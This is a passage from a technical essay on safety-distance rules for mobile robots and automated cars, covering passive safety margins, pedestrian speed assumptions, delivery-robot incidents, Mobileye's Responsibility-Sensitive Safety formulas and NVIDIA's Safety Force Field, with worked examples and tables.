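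*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies an earlier form of this rule to a walking robot. The robot can walk towards the curtain, so the closing speed is the robot's speed plus the person's. Its stopping time also depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. The study limits the robot's route and speed, and presents the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified one. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard behind the curtain rule, had already added distances for machines that move while people approach from an unknown direction (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2024).

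### How fast people walk and run

The walking speed in ISO 13855 is also 1.6 m/s, with 2 m/s for a reaching hand. The English text calls its speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". The French version describes them as timed, which suggests that someone measured them, but the German version, like the English, means only that the values have served well for a long time. The standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. It covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over.

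These limits suit workplaces closed to the public. The part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not apply to service robots in places open to the public. So an engineer who uses 1.6 m/s for a pavement robot is applying it outside the conditions for which ISO chose it.

*Step-Detection and Adaptive Step-Length Estimation for Pedestrian Dead-Reckoning at Various Walking Speeds*, a study of step counting with smartphones, collects earlier measurements of walking speed. Knoblauch and colleagues reported 1.25 m/s for pedestrians aged 14 to 64 and 0.97 m/s for older people. Bohannon and colleagues found mean comfortable speeds from 1.27 m/s among women to 1.46 m/s among men, and mean maximum speeds from 1.75 m/s among women to 2.53 m/s among men.

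A speed of 1.6 m/s is faster than the average person's ordinary walk and slower than the average person's fastest walk. An engineer can't infer much from these averages about how often people will exceed 1.6 m/s, because that depends on how speeds are spread around the average and how many people are in a hurry. Averages also can't provide the limit that the passive margin needs, which is a speed nobody exceeds.

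Running speeds are much higher. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, a paper on how farm robots detect people, compares several figures. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, simulates a running adult at 2.22 m/s and a child running into the road at 1.38 m/s. Another source gives top speeds of about 3.5 m/s for a five-year-old, about two and a half times the speed of Euro NCAP's child, and 6.78 m/s for a 35-year-old man. These top speeds are reached after a run-up, so a child starting from rest next to the robot would be slower.

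Each of these speeds gives the example robot a different passive margin:

| Assumed top speed of people | $V$ | Passive margin at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed in ISO 13855 | 1.6 m/s | 2.63 m |
| Running adult in Euro NCAP tests | 2.22 m/s | 3.37 m |
| Men's mean fastest walk | 2.53 m/s | 3.75 m |
| Five-year-old at full speed | 3.5 m/s | 4.91 m |
| Man of 35 at full speed | 6.78 m/s | 8.85 m |

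Suppose an engineer sets $V$ at 1.6 m/s and a five-year-old runs toward the robot faster than that. The robot begins to accelerate when the child is 2.63 metres away, as its rule permits. It starts to brake a tenth of a second later, when the child is 2.18 metres away. Half a second after that, the child reaches the robot while it is still moving at 0.6 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that nobody moves faster than $V$, and the child did.

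The engineer could allow for running children by making the robot slower. With a person two metres away, the factory formula lets a robot with the same brakes and reaction time travel at up to 0.86 m/s if people walk at 1.6 m/s, and 0.43 m/s if they may run at 3.5 m/s. A robot that measures people's speeds could keep the larger distance only from people who are running, but it would still need some allowance for a standing child who suddenly starts running.

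Cyclists usually move faster than pedestrians. In New Jersey, a delivery robot hit a man's bicycle, leaving him with a broken shoulder and a head injury, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. The article gives no speeds. If he was riding at an ordinary 4 or 5 m/s, a robot whose formula used a pedestrian's top speed could not have counted on stopping before they met, so the formula's assumption about how fast people move probably failed.

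### Robots among people

The proofs show what a robot may do, but there is little evidence of how well it performs in a crowd. PASSAVOID, a navigation method that Bouraine and colleagues published in 2012, stops a robot before it can collide with anything, a property called passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues note that its inventors had validated it only in simulation.

*The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* gives an idea of how much the rule would restrict a robot among people. In this experiment, 22 volunteers aged 19 to 35 walked along a corridor while an industrial mobile robot passed them at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 or 1.7 m/s, leaving a gap of 60, 80, 100 or 120 cm. The volunteers walked at an average of 1.00 ± 0.15 m/s. If 0.15 is the standard deviation, 1.6 m/s is four standard deviations above the average, and hardly anyone in the corridor would have reached it. But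 they were walking a short distance with no reason to hurry, and the researchers describe the volunteers' speed as a little below normal.

The experiment was about comfort, and the robot did not have to obey a passive safety rule. For a robot with the example robot's brakes and reaction time, and people who move at up to 1.5 m/s, the rule would have permitted only two of the sixteen combinations of speed and gap. Both are at 0.35 m/s, with gaps of 100 and 120 centimetres. The refined rule, which measures distance from the robot's path instead of from the robot, permits the same two. Stronger brakes would add others, but a robot that must assume the person beside it may turn and walk into it will pass people slowly or not at all.

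Calculations like this don't show how often such a robot would stop, freeze or make a detour on a busy pavement. News reports do show that delivery robots get stuck, and Engadget lists broken pavements and building works among the causes. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots in Hollywood, which appeared to belong to Serve Robotics, that ended up facing each other beside a group of police officers and paramedics. One backed out after half a minute, and the other stayed for about three minutes.

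People can also delay a robot on purpose. Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor in Philadelphia, stands in the way of delivery robots as a protest and told CNN that she typically delays them by 10 to 15 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that the police cited her for disorderly conduct and that she plans to continue. Her protest doesn't threaten passive safety, since the robot stops and nobody gets hurt, but it breaks the minimum-speed assumption in the proof that a robot will get across an intersection.

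### When the stopped robot is the hazard

Newspapers and broadcasters mostly report incidents that somebody filmed, so their stories can show how the second premise fails but not how often. The fleets are already large. Engadget cites a Transforma Insights estimate of 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025, and a forecast of 559,000 by 2035.

On 13 September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he collided with a Serve robot. By his account in CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025), he tried to overtake the robot on the right and it moved the same way. When he tried the left, it cut across him and braked hard, and they collided. The company said its system for predicting what pedestrians will do and giving way to them had instead put the robot in his path. It described the full stop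 that followed as the robot's "fail safe state".

If the robot had already stopped when it and the scooter touched, it had kept to passive safety and the second premise failed. If it slammed into the scooter, as CBS News writes, it was not passively safe. Passive friendly safety would have required the robot to leave the scooter room to stop when it cut in. Chaney-Gay was not injured, but he said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches. To protect somebody on crutches, an engineer would have to assume much weaker braking than the 3 m/s² in the earlier example, which would require a larger margin.

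A stopped robot can do harm without any physical contact. In Arizona, a delivery robot stopped when it came upon armed police outside a house and stayed until the operation was over, so the officers had to change their plan for entering. Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona* reports that the company defended the robot, saying it had stopped and waited safely, as designed. In Chicago, a dozen Coco Robotics robots crowded together on a narrow pavement and blocked pedestrians. One commenter with a disability called the scene a nightmare. Dir.bg's *Дузина роботи блокираха тротоар в Чикаго след необичаен технически проблем* reports that Coco blamed a technical fault and had the robots moving again within minutes.

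The second premise failed in both places and in Hollywood, where the robot that stayed was less than a foot from the people treating a patient. Passive friendly safety would not have helped, because everybody had room to stop. They needed the space that the robots occupied, and neither definition accounts for that need.

A robot on a road may endanger people who are not near it. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* (2026) gives the city transport company's figure of up to nine injured, while Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (2026) gives nine. Starship said its robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting,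 an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It has since routed its robots away from the junction.

The immediate cause was a perception error, but both premises fail here as well. A bus is far faster than any pedestrian, so a limit based on people's top speed doesn't cover it. And stopping on the crossing would have left the robot in front of the bus. Even a passive friendly robot might have caused the injuries, depending on the braking rate assumed for the bus. A bus travelling at 40 km/h whose driver reacts within a second needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and about 52 metres at a gentler 1.5 m/s². If the robot left only the shorter distance, the bus could stop without hitting it, but the hard braking could still make passengers fall.

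Stopping on a railway crossing is worse, because a train can rarely stop in time. On 15 January 2026, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stood on the tracks for about 15 minutes. Coco told FOX Business' *SEE IT* that the robot had suffered a rare hardware failure while crossing, and that human safety pilots monitor its robots in real time. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* reports that nobody was injured and that a train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop.

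The robot was not moving, so it could not have hurt anyone by driving into them, and under passive safety nothing went wrong. But the second premise failed. A robot should start to cross a railway line only if it can get all the way over before a train could arrive, and once on the tracks its fallback should be to keep going, not to brake. This robot's hardware had broken down and it could not drive, so somebody would have had to carry it off. An Uber Eats driver nearby called Coco to report its location, but the train came within minutes.

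## Safe distances and required responses between cars

Suppose one car is following another along a motorway, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Under the passive safety rule for robots, the second car could accelerate only if it was at least 186 metres back, because that rule allows for the first car turning round and driving straight at it. RSS requires about 43 metres, because it assumes that the car in front keeps going forwards and brakes no harder than some set rate.

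Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify such assumptions by the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS quantifies reasonable care. Three of its five rules cover cars on the same road: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The other two cover right of way and limited visibility.

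### The car in front

A following distance is safe if the car behind can avoid a collision even when the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. Suppose the car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². These values are illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice to regulators.

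In the half-second before it responds, the car behind covers 10 metres at its original speed of 20 m/s. Accelerating adds 0.4 metres and leaves the car at 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 57.8 metres to stop. It therefore travels 68.2 metres in all. The car in front travels 25 metres before it stops, and the car behind can use that stretch of road too. The safe distance is the difference, 43.2 metres. In symbols,

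$$d = \left[\, v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration during it, $b_r$ is the weakest braking of the rear car and $b_f$ the strongest braking of the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

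The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.2 m | 2.2 s |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 23.9 m | 1.2 s |
| rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14.3 m | 0.7 s |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
| rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |
| response time of 1 second | 62.6 m | 3.1 s |
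| front car may stop instantly | 68.2 m | 3.4 s |

Raising the rear car's braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the safe distance. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) presents the formula as a precise version of the advice to new drivers to leave a two- or three-second gap. At 4 m/s² the formula gives a gap consistent with that advice, but at 6 m/s² the gap is little more than one second.

Assuming a higher braking rate for the rear car, such as 6 m/s², shortens the following distance, but it also commits the car to braking at least that hard whenever the distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher rate for automated cars than for human drivers, because automated cars can brake more effectively, and different values for wet roads, ice and snow. The car then has to recognise the road conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that conditions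 vary so much that it is hard to keep RSS both safe and permissive enough for normal driving. If the manufacturer assumes the grip of the worst road, the car keeps a long distance on every road, but if it assumes better grip, it needs to be sure that the actual road provides it.

The rear car cannot determine the other limit, the strongest braking of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the choice of value as a trade-off, since a high value covers more real cars but makes driving timid. With no limit, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary.

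The formula also assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because it compares the cars' positions only after both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the cars can be closest while both are still moving. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 20 m/s, but the gap would shrink by 2.4 metres before the rear car had slowed to the front car's speed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that the rule is safe and optimal under its conditions. The proof uses KeYmaera X, the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for robots.

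### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

The car behind isn't always at fault for a collision. A driver might stop at a safe distance from a parked car, which then reverses fast into a space and hits him. RSS therefore goes by the direction in which the cars are moving. If they are moving towards each other, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances:

$$d = \frac{v_1 + v_1'}{2}\rho + \frac{v_1'^2}{2b_c} + \frac{v_2 + v_2'}{2}\rho + \frac{v_2'^2}{2b}$$

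$v_1$ and $v_2$ are the cars' speeds, and $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ are the speeds they may reach by the end of the response time. The car on its own side of the road may brake at a gentler rate, $b_c$, than the car on the wrong side. Suppose a car pulls out to overtake and meets an oncoming car, both travelling at 20 m/s. If the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming one at 3 m/s², they need 68 and 87 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 156 metres.

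Sideways distance needs more definitions because cars never hold a perfectly straight course. RSS measures sideways position relative to the lane, so a car that follows a bend isn't moving sideways. It also counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car drifts a few centimetres and comes back before it has moved half of a set distance $\mu$.

The worst case is again a late response. Both cars may accelerate towards each other until the response time is over, and then each brakes sideways, which means that it steers so as to end its sideways motion. When they have finished, at least $\mu$ must remain between them. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the cars' sideways speeds towards each other, $u_1'$ and $u_2'$ those speeds after the response time, and $b_s$ the sideways braking. Then

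$$d_s = \mu + \left[\, \frac{u_1 + u_1'}{2}\rho + \frac{u_1'^2}{2b_s} + \frac{u_2 + u_2'}{2}\rho + \frac{u_2'^2}{2b_s} \,\right]_+$$

In this example, cars may accelerate sideways at up to 0.5 m/s² while they respond and then brake sideways at 1 m/s², and $\mu$ is 0.2 metres. A van drifts at 1 m/s towards a car that is staying in the middle of its lane. In the worst case, the van moves 0.56 metres before it responds and another 0.78 metres while it straightens up. The car might drift 0.09 metres while it responds and corrects. With $\mu$ added, the safe sideways distance is 1.64 metres. If both vehicles held their lanes, it would be 0.39 metres.

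### A van cuts in

Two vehicles can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe. Vehicles in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise without being in danger, and vehicles in the same lane are always too close sideways.

Suppose an automated car is in the right-hand lane of a motorway and a van is 15 metres ahead in the lane to its left, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If the van were directly in front, the car would need a gap of 43 metres. But the two are 2 metres apart sideways and need only 0.39 metres as long as both hold their lanes, so the situation isn't dangerous.

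Then the van's driver steers right until the van is moving sideways at 1 m/s. When the sideways gap shrinks to 1.64 metres, it becomes unsafe too, and the situation is dangerous. RSS calls this moment the danger threshold.

Each vehicle's required action, called its proper response, depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. Here it was the sideways distance, so both have to respond sideways. During the response time of half a second, they may steer freely as long as they don't accelerate sideways at more than 0.5 m/s². After that, the van has to brake sideways at 1 m/s² or more until it stops moving towards the car. The car has no sideways motion to stop, so it only has to avoid moving towards the van. Neither has to slow down yet. If both comply, at least 20 centimetres remain between them, and the van's driver has to wait for a better gap.

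The van could have cut in properly from further ahead. At 50 metres the lengthwise distance is safe, so the van may move across without creating a dangerous situation. If it then slows down, this time the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, so the car must respond. After its response time, the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The van's only duty is to brake no harder than 8 m/s².

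In either version, the van could later be 15 metres ahead of the car in the same lane, so investigators could not tell from a photograph of that moment who had to respond. They would need a record of both distances from before the danger threshold.

The required gap also depends on both vehicles' speeds. If the van were passing at 25 m/s, it could cut in 29 metres ahead of the car, and at a little over 33 m/s the formula would require no lengthwise gap at all. In front of a car approaching at 30 m/s, a van at 20 m/s would need 114 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter rule, that a driver who changes lanes must never affect anybody else's driving, as too cautious because a car that obeyed it would hold up traffic.

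*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses these definitions, except that it requires only the lengthwise response when both distances become unsafe at the same moment. The original rule requires both responses.

### Who is responsible

Under RSS, a driver or automated car is responsible for an accident if it did not make its proper response. If the van's driver keeps moving across and hits the car, he is responsible. If he straightens up in time and the car drifts into the van, the car is responsible. Each party is judged separately, so both can be responsible. If nothing hides them from each other, a collision can happen only if at least one of them fails to make its proper response.

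Mobileye has changed its term for the start of the danger since it first published the rules. *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies them to 37 types of crash from a US government catalogue, calls it the "blame time". The last version of the original paper, from 2018, calls it the danger threshold but still uses the old term in a few definitions. The definitions of this moment also differ slightly, as Mobileye's fact sheet defines it as the last moment before the dangerous situation and the original paper as the first moment of it.

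The mathematics is the same under either term, but the two terms mean different things. The formulas determine whether someone broke a rule whose numbers were fixed beforehand. Whether a court would blame the same person is a legal question, and the paper that introduced RSS describes it as an interpretation of the duty of care.

### When the other driver doesn't respond

If the van's driver ignores his duty, the car could obey the rules described so far and still be hit. RSS therefore requires the car to make an extra evasive effort, but only once the other party has failed to respond. In this example, that is at least half a second after the danger threshold is crossed. By then, if the van has kept its sideways speed, about 1.1 metres remain between the two vehicles.

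The car predicts where the van will go from its present speed and acceleration, assuming that a braking van will brake until it stops and an accelerating van will keep accelerating. It then looks for an evasive manoeuvre, a path that avoids a collision with the predicted van and ends with the situation no longer dangerous. The manoeuvre must be "legal" in the RSS sense, not the traffic-law sense, which means it must begin within the car's proper responses to everybody else on the road and stay within set limits on steering and braking. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out.

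In the example, if the van moves into the lane and continues at 20 m/s, the car can brake gently at 2 m/s². After about 2.2 seconds the gap has grown to 20 metres, which is enough because the car has slowed to 15.6 m/s. The two wouldn't have collided if both had kept the same speed, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want dangerous situations to end quickly.

If the van cuts in and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the car would hit it if it braked at only 4 m/s² after half a second. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would stop five metres short. The limits on evasive manoeuvres permit 8 m/s², so the car has to brake that hard if its brakes can. If it can but doesn't, it shares responsibility for the crash with the van's driver, who caused the situation.

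Mobileye describes this duty in different ways. Its paper on the 37 crash types calls it "minimal evasive effort" and describes moderate braking behind a vehicle that has cut in. On its page about the five rules, Mobileye says the car may have to veer into the next lane even if that breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders. The 2019 explanation requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so "safely and legally". It also has the car move away from an intruding vehicle until the sideways distance is safe again, whereas the basic response in the formal definition only forbids the car from moving closer. An engineer would have to choose between these versions, which lead to different behaviour when the next lane is free but separated by a solid line.

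On a busy road, a car may have to respond to several nearby cars at once. It works out its response to each one separately and then follows the strictest limits. This works because the basic responses never require a car to speed up. If they required a tailgated driver to accelerate, he might have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. The drawback is that RSS does not require a tailgated driver to help, even when speeding up a little would be harmless.

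### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The main rival method comes from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops software for automated cars. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the principle that everybody in traffic should carry out a safety procedure before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is to brake at least as hard as a set schedule requires and to line up with the road. Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, an independent summary of the method, adds that every such procedure must bring the vehicle to a full stop in finite time.

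The method then computes every position a vehicle could occupy at each future moment if it carried out the procedure, from the weakest braking the procedure permits to the strongest the vehicle can manage. Nistér and colleagues call these positions the vehicle's claimed set. Two vehicles have no duties to each other while their claimed sets don't overlap. When the sets are about to overlap, each vehicle must carry out its procedure or do something at least as good.

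For one car following another, the calculation is much like the one in RSS. With the braking rates from the earlier example, the rear car's claimed set extends up to 50 metres ahead of it, and the front car could stop after 25, so the two sets meet when the cars are 25 metres apart. RSS requires 43 metres, and the extra 18 come from the response time and possible acceleration during it. Nistér and colleagues leave those out of the core constraints because they think a standard should prescribe only behaviour that others can observe from outside. A car with slow sensors has to begin its calculations earlier, but its maker decides how. NVIDIA's engineers write that the version for real cars includes margins for reaction time.

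The method measures the overlap with a number called the safety potential, which it uses to decide what counts as "at least as good". One way to calculate the potential is to add up how long each vehicle would keep moving after their claimed sets first touched. In the example of the van that cuts in 15 metres ahead, if the van braked as hard as it could and the car braked at 4 m/s², the car would reach the van after about 2.8 seconds but need five seconds in total to stop, so the car contributes 2.2 seconds. A vehicle may choose any steering and braking that reduces the potential at least as fast as its safety procedure would. The "force field" in the method's name is the rate at which the potential changes with a vehicle's position and speed.

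NVIDIA's software module checks for a collision between its own car and each neighbour after all of them have carried out their procedures. It turns each predicted collision into limits on the car's controls and corrects any command that breaks them.

In the cut-in, the Safety Force Field requires the van to steer back but not to brake, since speeding up would open the gap. The car behind must also respond, by braking or by doing something better, such as braking and swerving away. It can't wait for the van's driver to break a rule first, as it could under RSS, but the duty to respond starts later. A van moving sideways at 1 m/s can straighten up within half a metre at the rate used above, so without added margins its claimed set doesn't touch the car's until they are half a metre apart sideways. Under RSS, the situation is already dangerous at 1.64 metres.

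The Safety Force Field also calculates its limits from only the vehicles' present positions and motion, whereas under RSS the car has to keep track of which distance became unsafe last. Nistér and colleagues permit a swerve where it improves the situation, but they warn that nobody can guarantee it will work and that it may endanger others. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre if the car can find a legal one.

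The Safety Force Field criticizes methods such as RSS mainly for how they handle slow, dense traffic. A driver merging into a queue usually pushes in diagonally, so the car is partly in the other lane before it is clear of the car behind. A method that always requires either a safe lengthwise or a safe sideways distance rules this out. The Safety Force Field combines the two directions in one calculation, so the driver may push in as long as the claimed sets don't overlap.

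The RSS formula supports this, at least for ordinary lanes. For two cars moving at 2 m/s, with the values from the example, it requires 2.7 metres between bumpers before the merging car comes close sideways. Drivers in a slow queue often leave less. About half of the required distance comes from assuming that the car behind might accelerate at 3 m/s² for half a second. An engineer could assume gentler acceleration in a queue, but even with no acceleration the formula would require 1.25 metres.

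## Right of way, pedestrians and people hidden from view

The lengthwise and sideways distances in RSS suit cars on the same road, but they don't work where two roads meet. If a driver on a main road measured everything along his own lane, a car approaching on a side street would seem to be moving sideways towards him at full speed, and he would have to slow down even though it was about to stop at a stop sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat each road through a junction as a separate route, measure each car's motion along its own route, and give one route priority over the other.

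### Routes that cross

Suppose a van on a side street is driving at 10 m/s towards a main road, where a car with priority is travelling at 20 m/s. With the values from the previous section (half a second to respond, up to 3 m/s² of acceleration in that time, then braking at 4 m/s²), the van needs up to 21.9 metres to stop. While the van is further than that from the main road, the distance between the two vehicles is safe and the car can ignore the van. If the van comes closer, it has to brake and the car may drive on normally.

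Suppose the van has stopped at the line and its driver wants to pull out. Under RSS, the driver may go if the van is in front, meaning nearer to the crossing, and the car could still stop behind it. The car needs up to 68.2 metres to stop, so the van may pull out when the car is 70 metres away, but not when it is 60 metres away. If the gap becomes unsafe after the van has properly pulled out, the car has to brake, despite its priority, and the van may continue.

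The distance can also be safe in a third way, which covers a driver who edges out until the front of his van is slightly into the main road. For each point that both vehicles might cross, RSS calculates the range of times when each could arrive, and the distance is safe if the two ranges never overlap. Only the strip of road that each vehicle might occupy counts, so the car can restore a safe distance by moving over, as Mobileye's paper on the 37 crash types illustrates. If the ranges begin to overlap, both vehicles must brake.

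A driver often can't tell which route another car will take, for example because it may turn. The driver then has to check every possible route and obey all the resulting limits. A car park has no routes, so RSS compares the paths that the vehicles could follow. It assumes that a braking driver roughly follows a circle, because a car drives in a circle when its steering wheel is held still.

### The car stuck at the red light

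A route with a green light has priority over a route with a red one, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not blame every collision on the driver who had the red light. Their principle is that "right of way is given, not taken". In their example, a car whose light is red is stuck in the middle of the junction, and an approaching car with a green light has to brake because it is far enough away to stop.

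At 50 km/h the approaching car needs up to 37 metres to stop. If its driver sees the stuck car from 60 metres away, he can stop in time, and under RSS he is responsible if he hits it. If the other car instead runs the red light when he is only 20 metres from the junction, its driver is responsible, since the distance was safe until then only because that car could still have stopped before entering. The driver with the green light still has a duty to take evasive action.

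For the stuck car, the formal rule makes the driver who had the green light fully responsible, because the car in front has no duty to do anything. In the introduction to the original paper, the car that fails to brake only shares the responsibility. Mobileye concedes that people would often also blame whoever violated the right of way. It answers that RSS only has to make sure it never clears an automated car that people would blame, and that an automated car with priority will always yield if it can.

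That answer covers only half of the cases, because the automated car may also be the one on the side street. Mobileye considers the ability of such a car to merge assertively an advantage of RSS. If the car pulls out 70 metres ahead of a human driver who is slow to brake, it is not to blame under RSS, though many people would say that it should have waited.

A planner can also use the principle to decide who goes first. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, observe that most planners treat other cars as moving obstacles, so going second always seems the best option. Two cars with such planners might both wait at a narrow stretch of road. Their planner assumes others will cooperate and goes first where that is best overall, but always keeps a plan for yielding in case the other driver doesn't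 cooperate. They tested it only in simulation.

### Three pedestrians

RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians, with different numbers and different assumptions about where they may go. On a zebra crossing or the pavement of a fast road, a pedestrian's route is clear. On a residential street, a standing pedestrian might set off in any direction, but a moving one can change direction only at a limited rate. Pedestrians have priority on residential streets, cars have it on roads with pavements, and at a signalled crossing it changes with the light.

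In the first of three examples, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a woman standing on a residential street. They assume that she responds within half a second and speeds up and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², compared with an estimate they cite of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. She could move 25 centimetres before she responds, reaching 1 m/s, and another 25 centimetres while she stops, so a car must be able to stop or pass without coming within 50 centimetres of her.

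The arithmetic is right, but it assumes she will stop, even though she has priority on that street. A car could pass her at 30 km/h with 60 centimetres to spare, plus a little for its own steering, and if she kept walking into its path, she would have broken the rule. Some traffic law is stricter. *When a vulnerable road user is hit by a passing vehicle*, a guide from British Columbia's public car insurer, ICBC, says drivers there must leave 1 to 1.5 metres, depending on the place and the speed limit. In its example, a driver who passes a person on a kick scooter too closely bears 100% of the fault.

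The second pedestrian is waiting at a red light in front of a zebra crossing. An approaching car may assume that he will stay on the pavement, so it needn't slow down. If he steps out anyway while the car is still at a safe distance, which is 37 metres at 50 km/h, the car has to brake and let him cross. If he steps out when the car is closer than that and it hits him, the car isn't responsible. The duty to take evasive action should narrow this exception, since a car that braked at 8 m/s² instead of 4 would need only about 22 metres.

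The third is running along a residential street at 10 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the distance he needs at "roughly 15m", using the same values as for the standing woman, but those values give 5.2 metres. He covers 1.64 metres before he responds, speeding up from 2.78 to 3.78 m/s, and 3.57 metres while braking. To need 15 metres, he would have to take a second and a half to respond or brake at only about 0.5 m/s². The 15-metre figure remains in the last version of the paper, from 2018, and Mobileye repeats it.

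The difference matters because fault under RSS depends on this distance. If a car enters the runner's path further away than his stopping distance and he runs into it, he is responsible. A car that pulled across 10 metres ahead of him would be at fault if his stopping distance were 15 metres, but not if it were 5.2 metres.

### The child behind the parked car

Mobileye uses the runner's distance again for hidden pedestrians. A child chasing a ball at 10 km/h may be behind any car in a row of parked ones. In Mobileye's drawing, a passing car's camera first sees the child when the two are 0.3 metres apart lengthwise. If the child's safe distance is 15 metres, she is too close to the car wherever it drives on the street, so the car would have to be able to stop within those 0.3 metres. A car moving at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 metres to stop, so the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s,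 even five metres from the parked cars.

With the corrected distance, the argument is weaker on wide streets, where a car six metres from the parked cars would be outside the child's 5.2 metres and could drive faster. The conclusion still holds for most cars, which pass within a metre or two. With the response time and braking used above, a car that has to stop within 0.3 metres can drive at only about 0.5 m/s.

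Mobileye considers this too defensive and proposes a weaker rule. A car that has been driving at a reasonable speed is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who was hidden if it does not speed up after the pedestrian comes into view and, once its response time is over, brakes until it stops or hits the pedestrian. Its average speed from when the pedestrian comes into view until the collision must also be lower than the pedestrian's.

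An engineer can turn this into a speed limit. Both averages cover the same stretch of time, so the condition amounts to the car travelling a shorter distance than the pedestrian. A child who runs out from between parked cars has to cover at least the gap $x$ between them and the moving car. The car therefore meets the condition, however fast or slowly the child moves, if it can stop within less than $x$. A car at speed $v$ covers $v\rho$ before it responds and $v^2/2a$ while it brakes at rate $a$. Setting the sum equal to $x$ and solving for $v$ gives

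$$v = a\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{a}}\right).$$

The table uses a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s². It also gives the car's speed when it hits a child who runs at Mobileye's 10 km/h or at 3.5 m/s, roughly the top speed of a five-year-old.

| Gap to the parked cars | Speed limit | Speed on hitting a child at 10 km/h | Speed on hitting a child at 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
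| 1 m | 1.5 m/s (5 km/h) | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) | 1.6 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) | car has stopped | 0.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) | car has stopped | car has stopped |

The rule limits the speed of collisions but doesn't prevent them. It is also far stricter than ordinary driving. To pass parked cars at 30 km/h, a car would have to stay almost 13 metres away from them, which few streets have room for.

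In the last version of the original paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead require a car to allow for a road user in every hidden place, unless that road user would be behaving unreasonably. A driver who joins a main road from behind a building may assume that nobody on that road is driving above some speed limit. A driver who passes a parked bus may assume that a car hidden in front of it isn't pulling out quickly. A driver may also assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into the car's path.

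On that last assumption, a car doesn't have to slow down for the parked cars. Suppose it passes them at 50 km/h and a child steps out ten metres ahead. Even if the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it hits her at about 43 km/h, and it has obeyed the rules. But the paper allows the assumed speeds to depend on place, priority and other conditions, and it requires a car to keep to the speed that others may assume of it when they can't see it. A regulator could therefore set a low limit for cars beside parked ones, though the paper gives no values.

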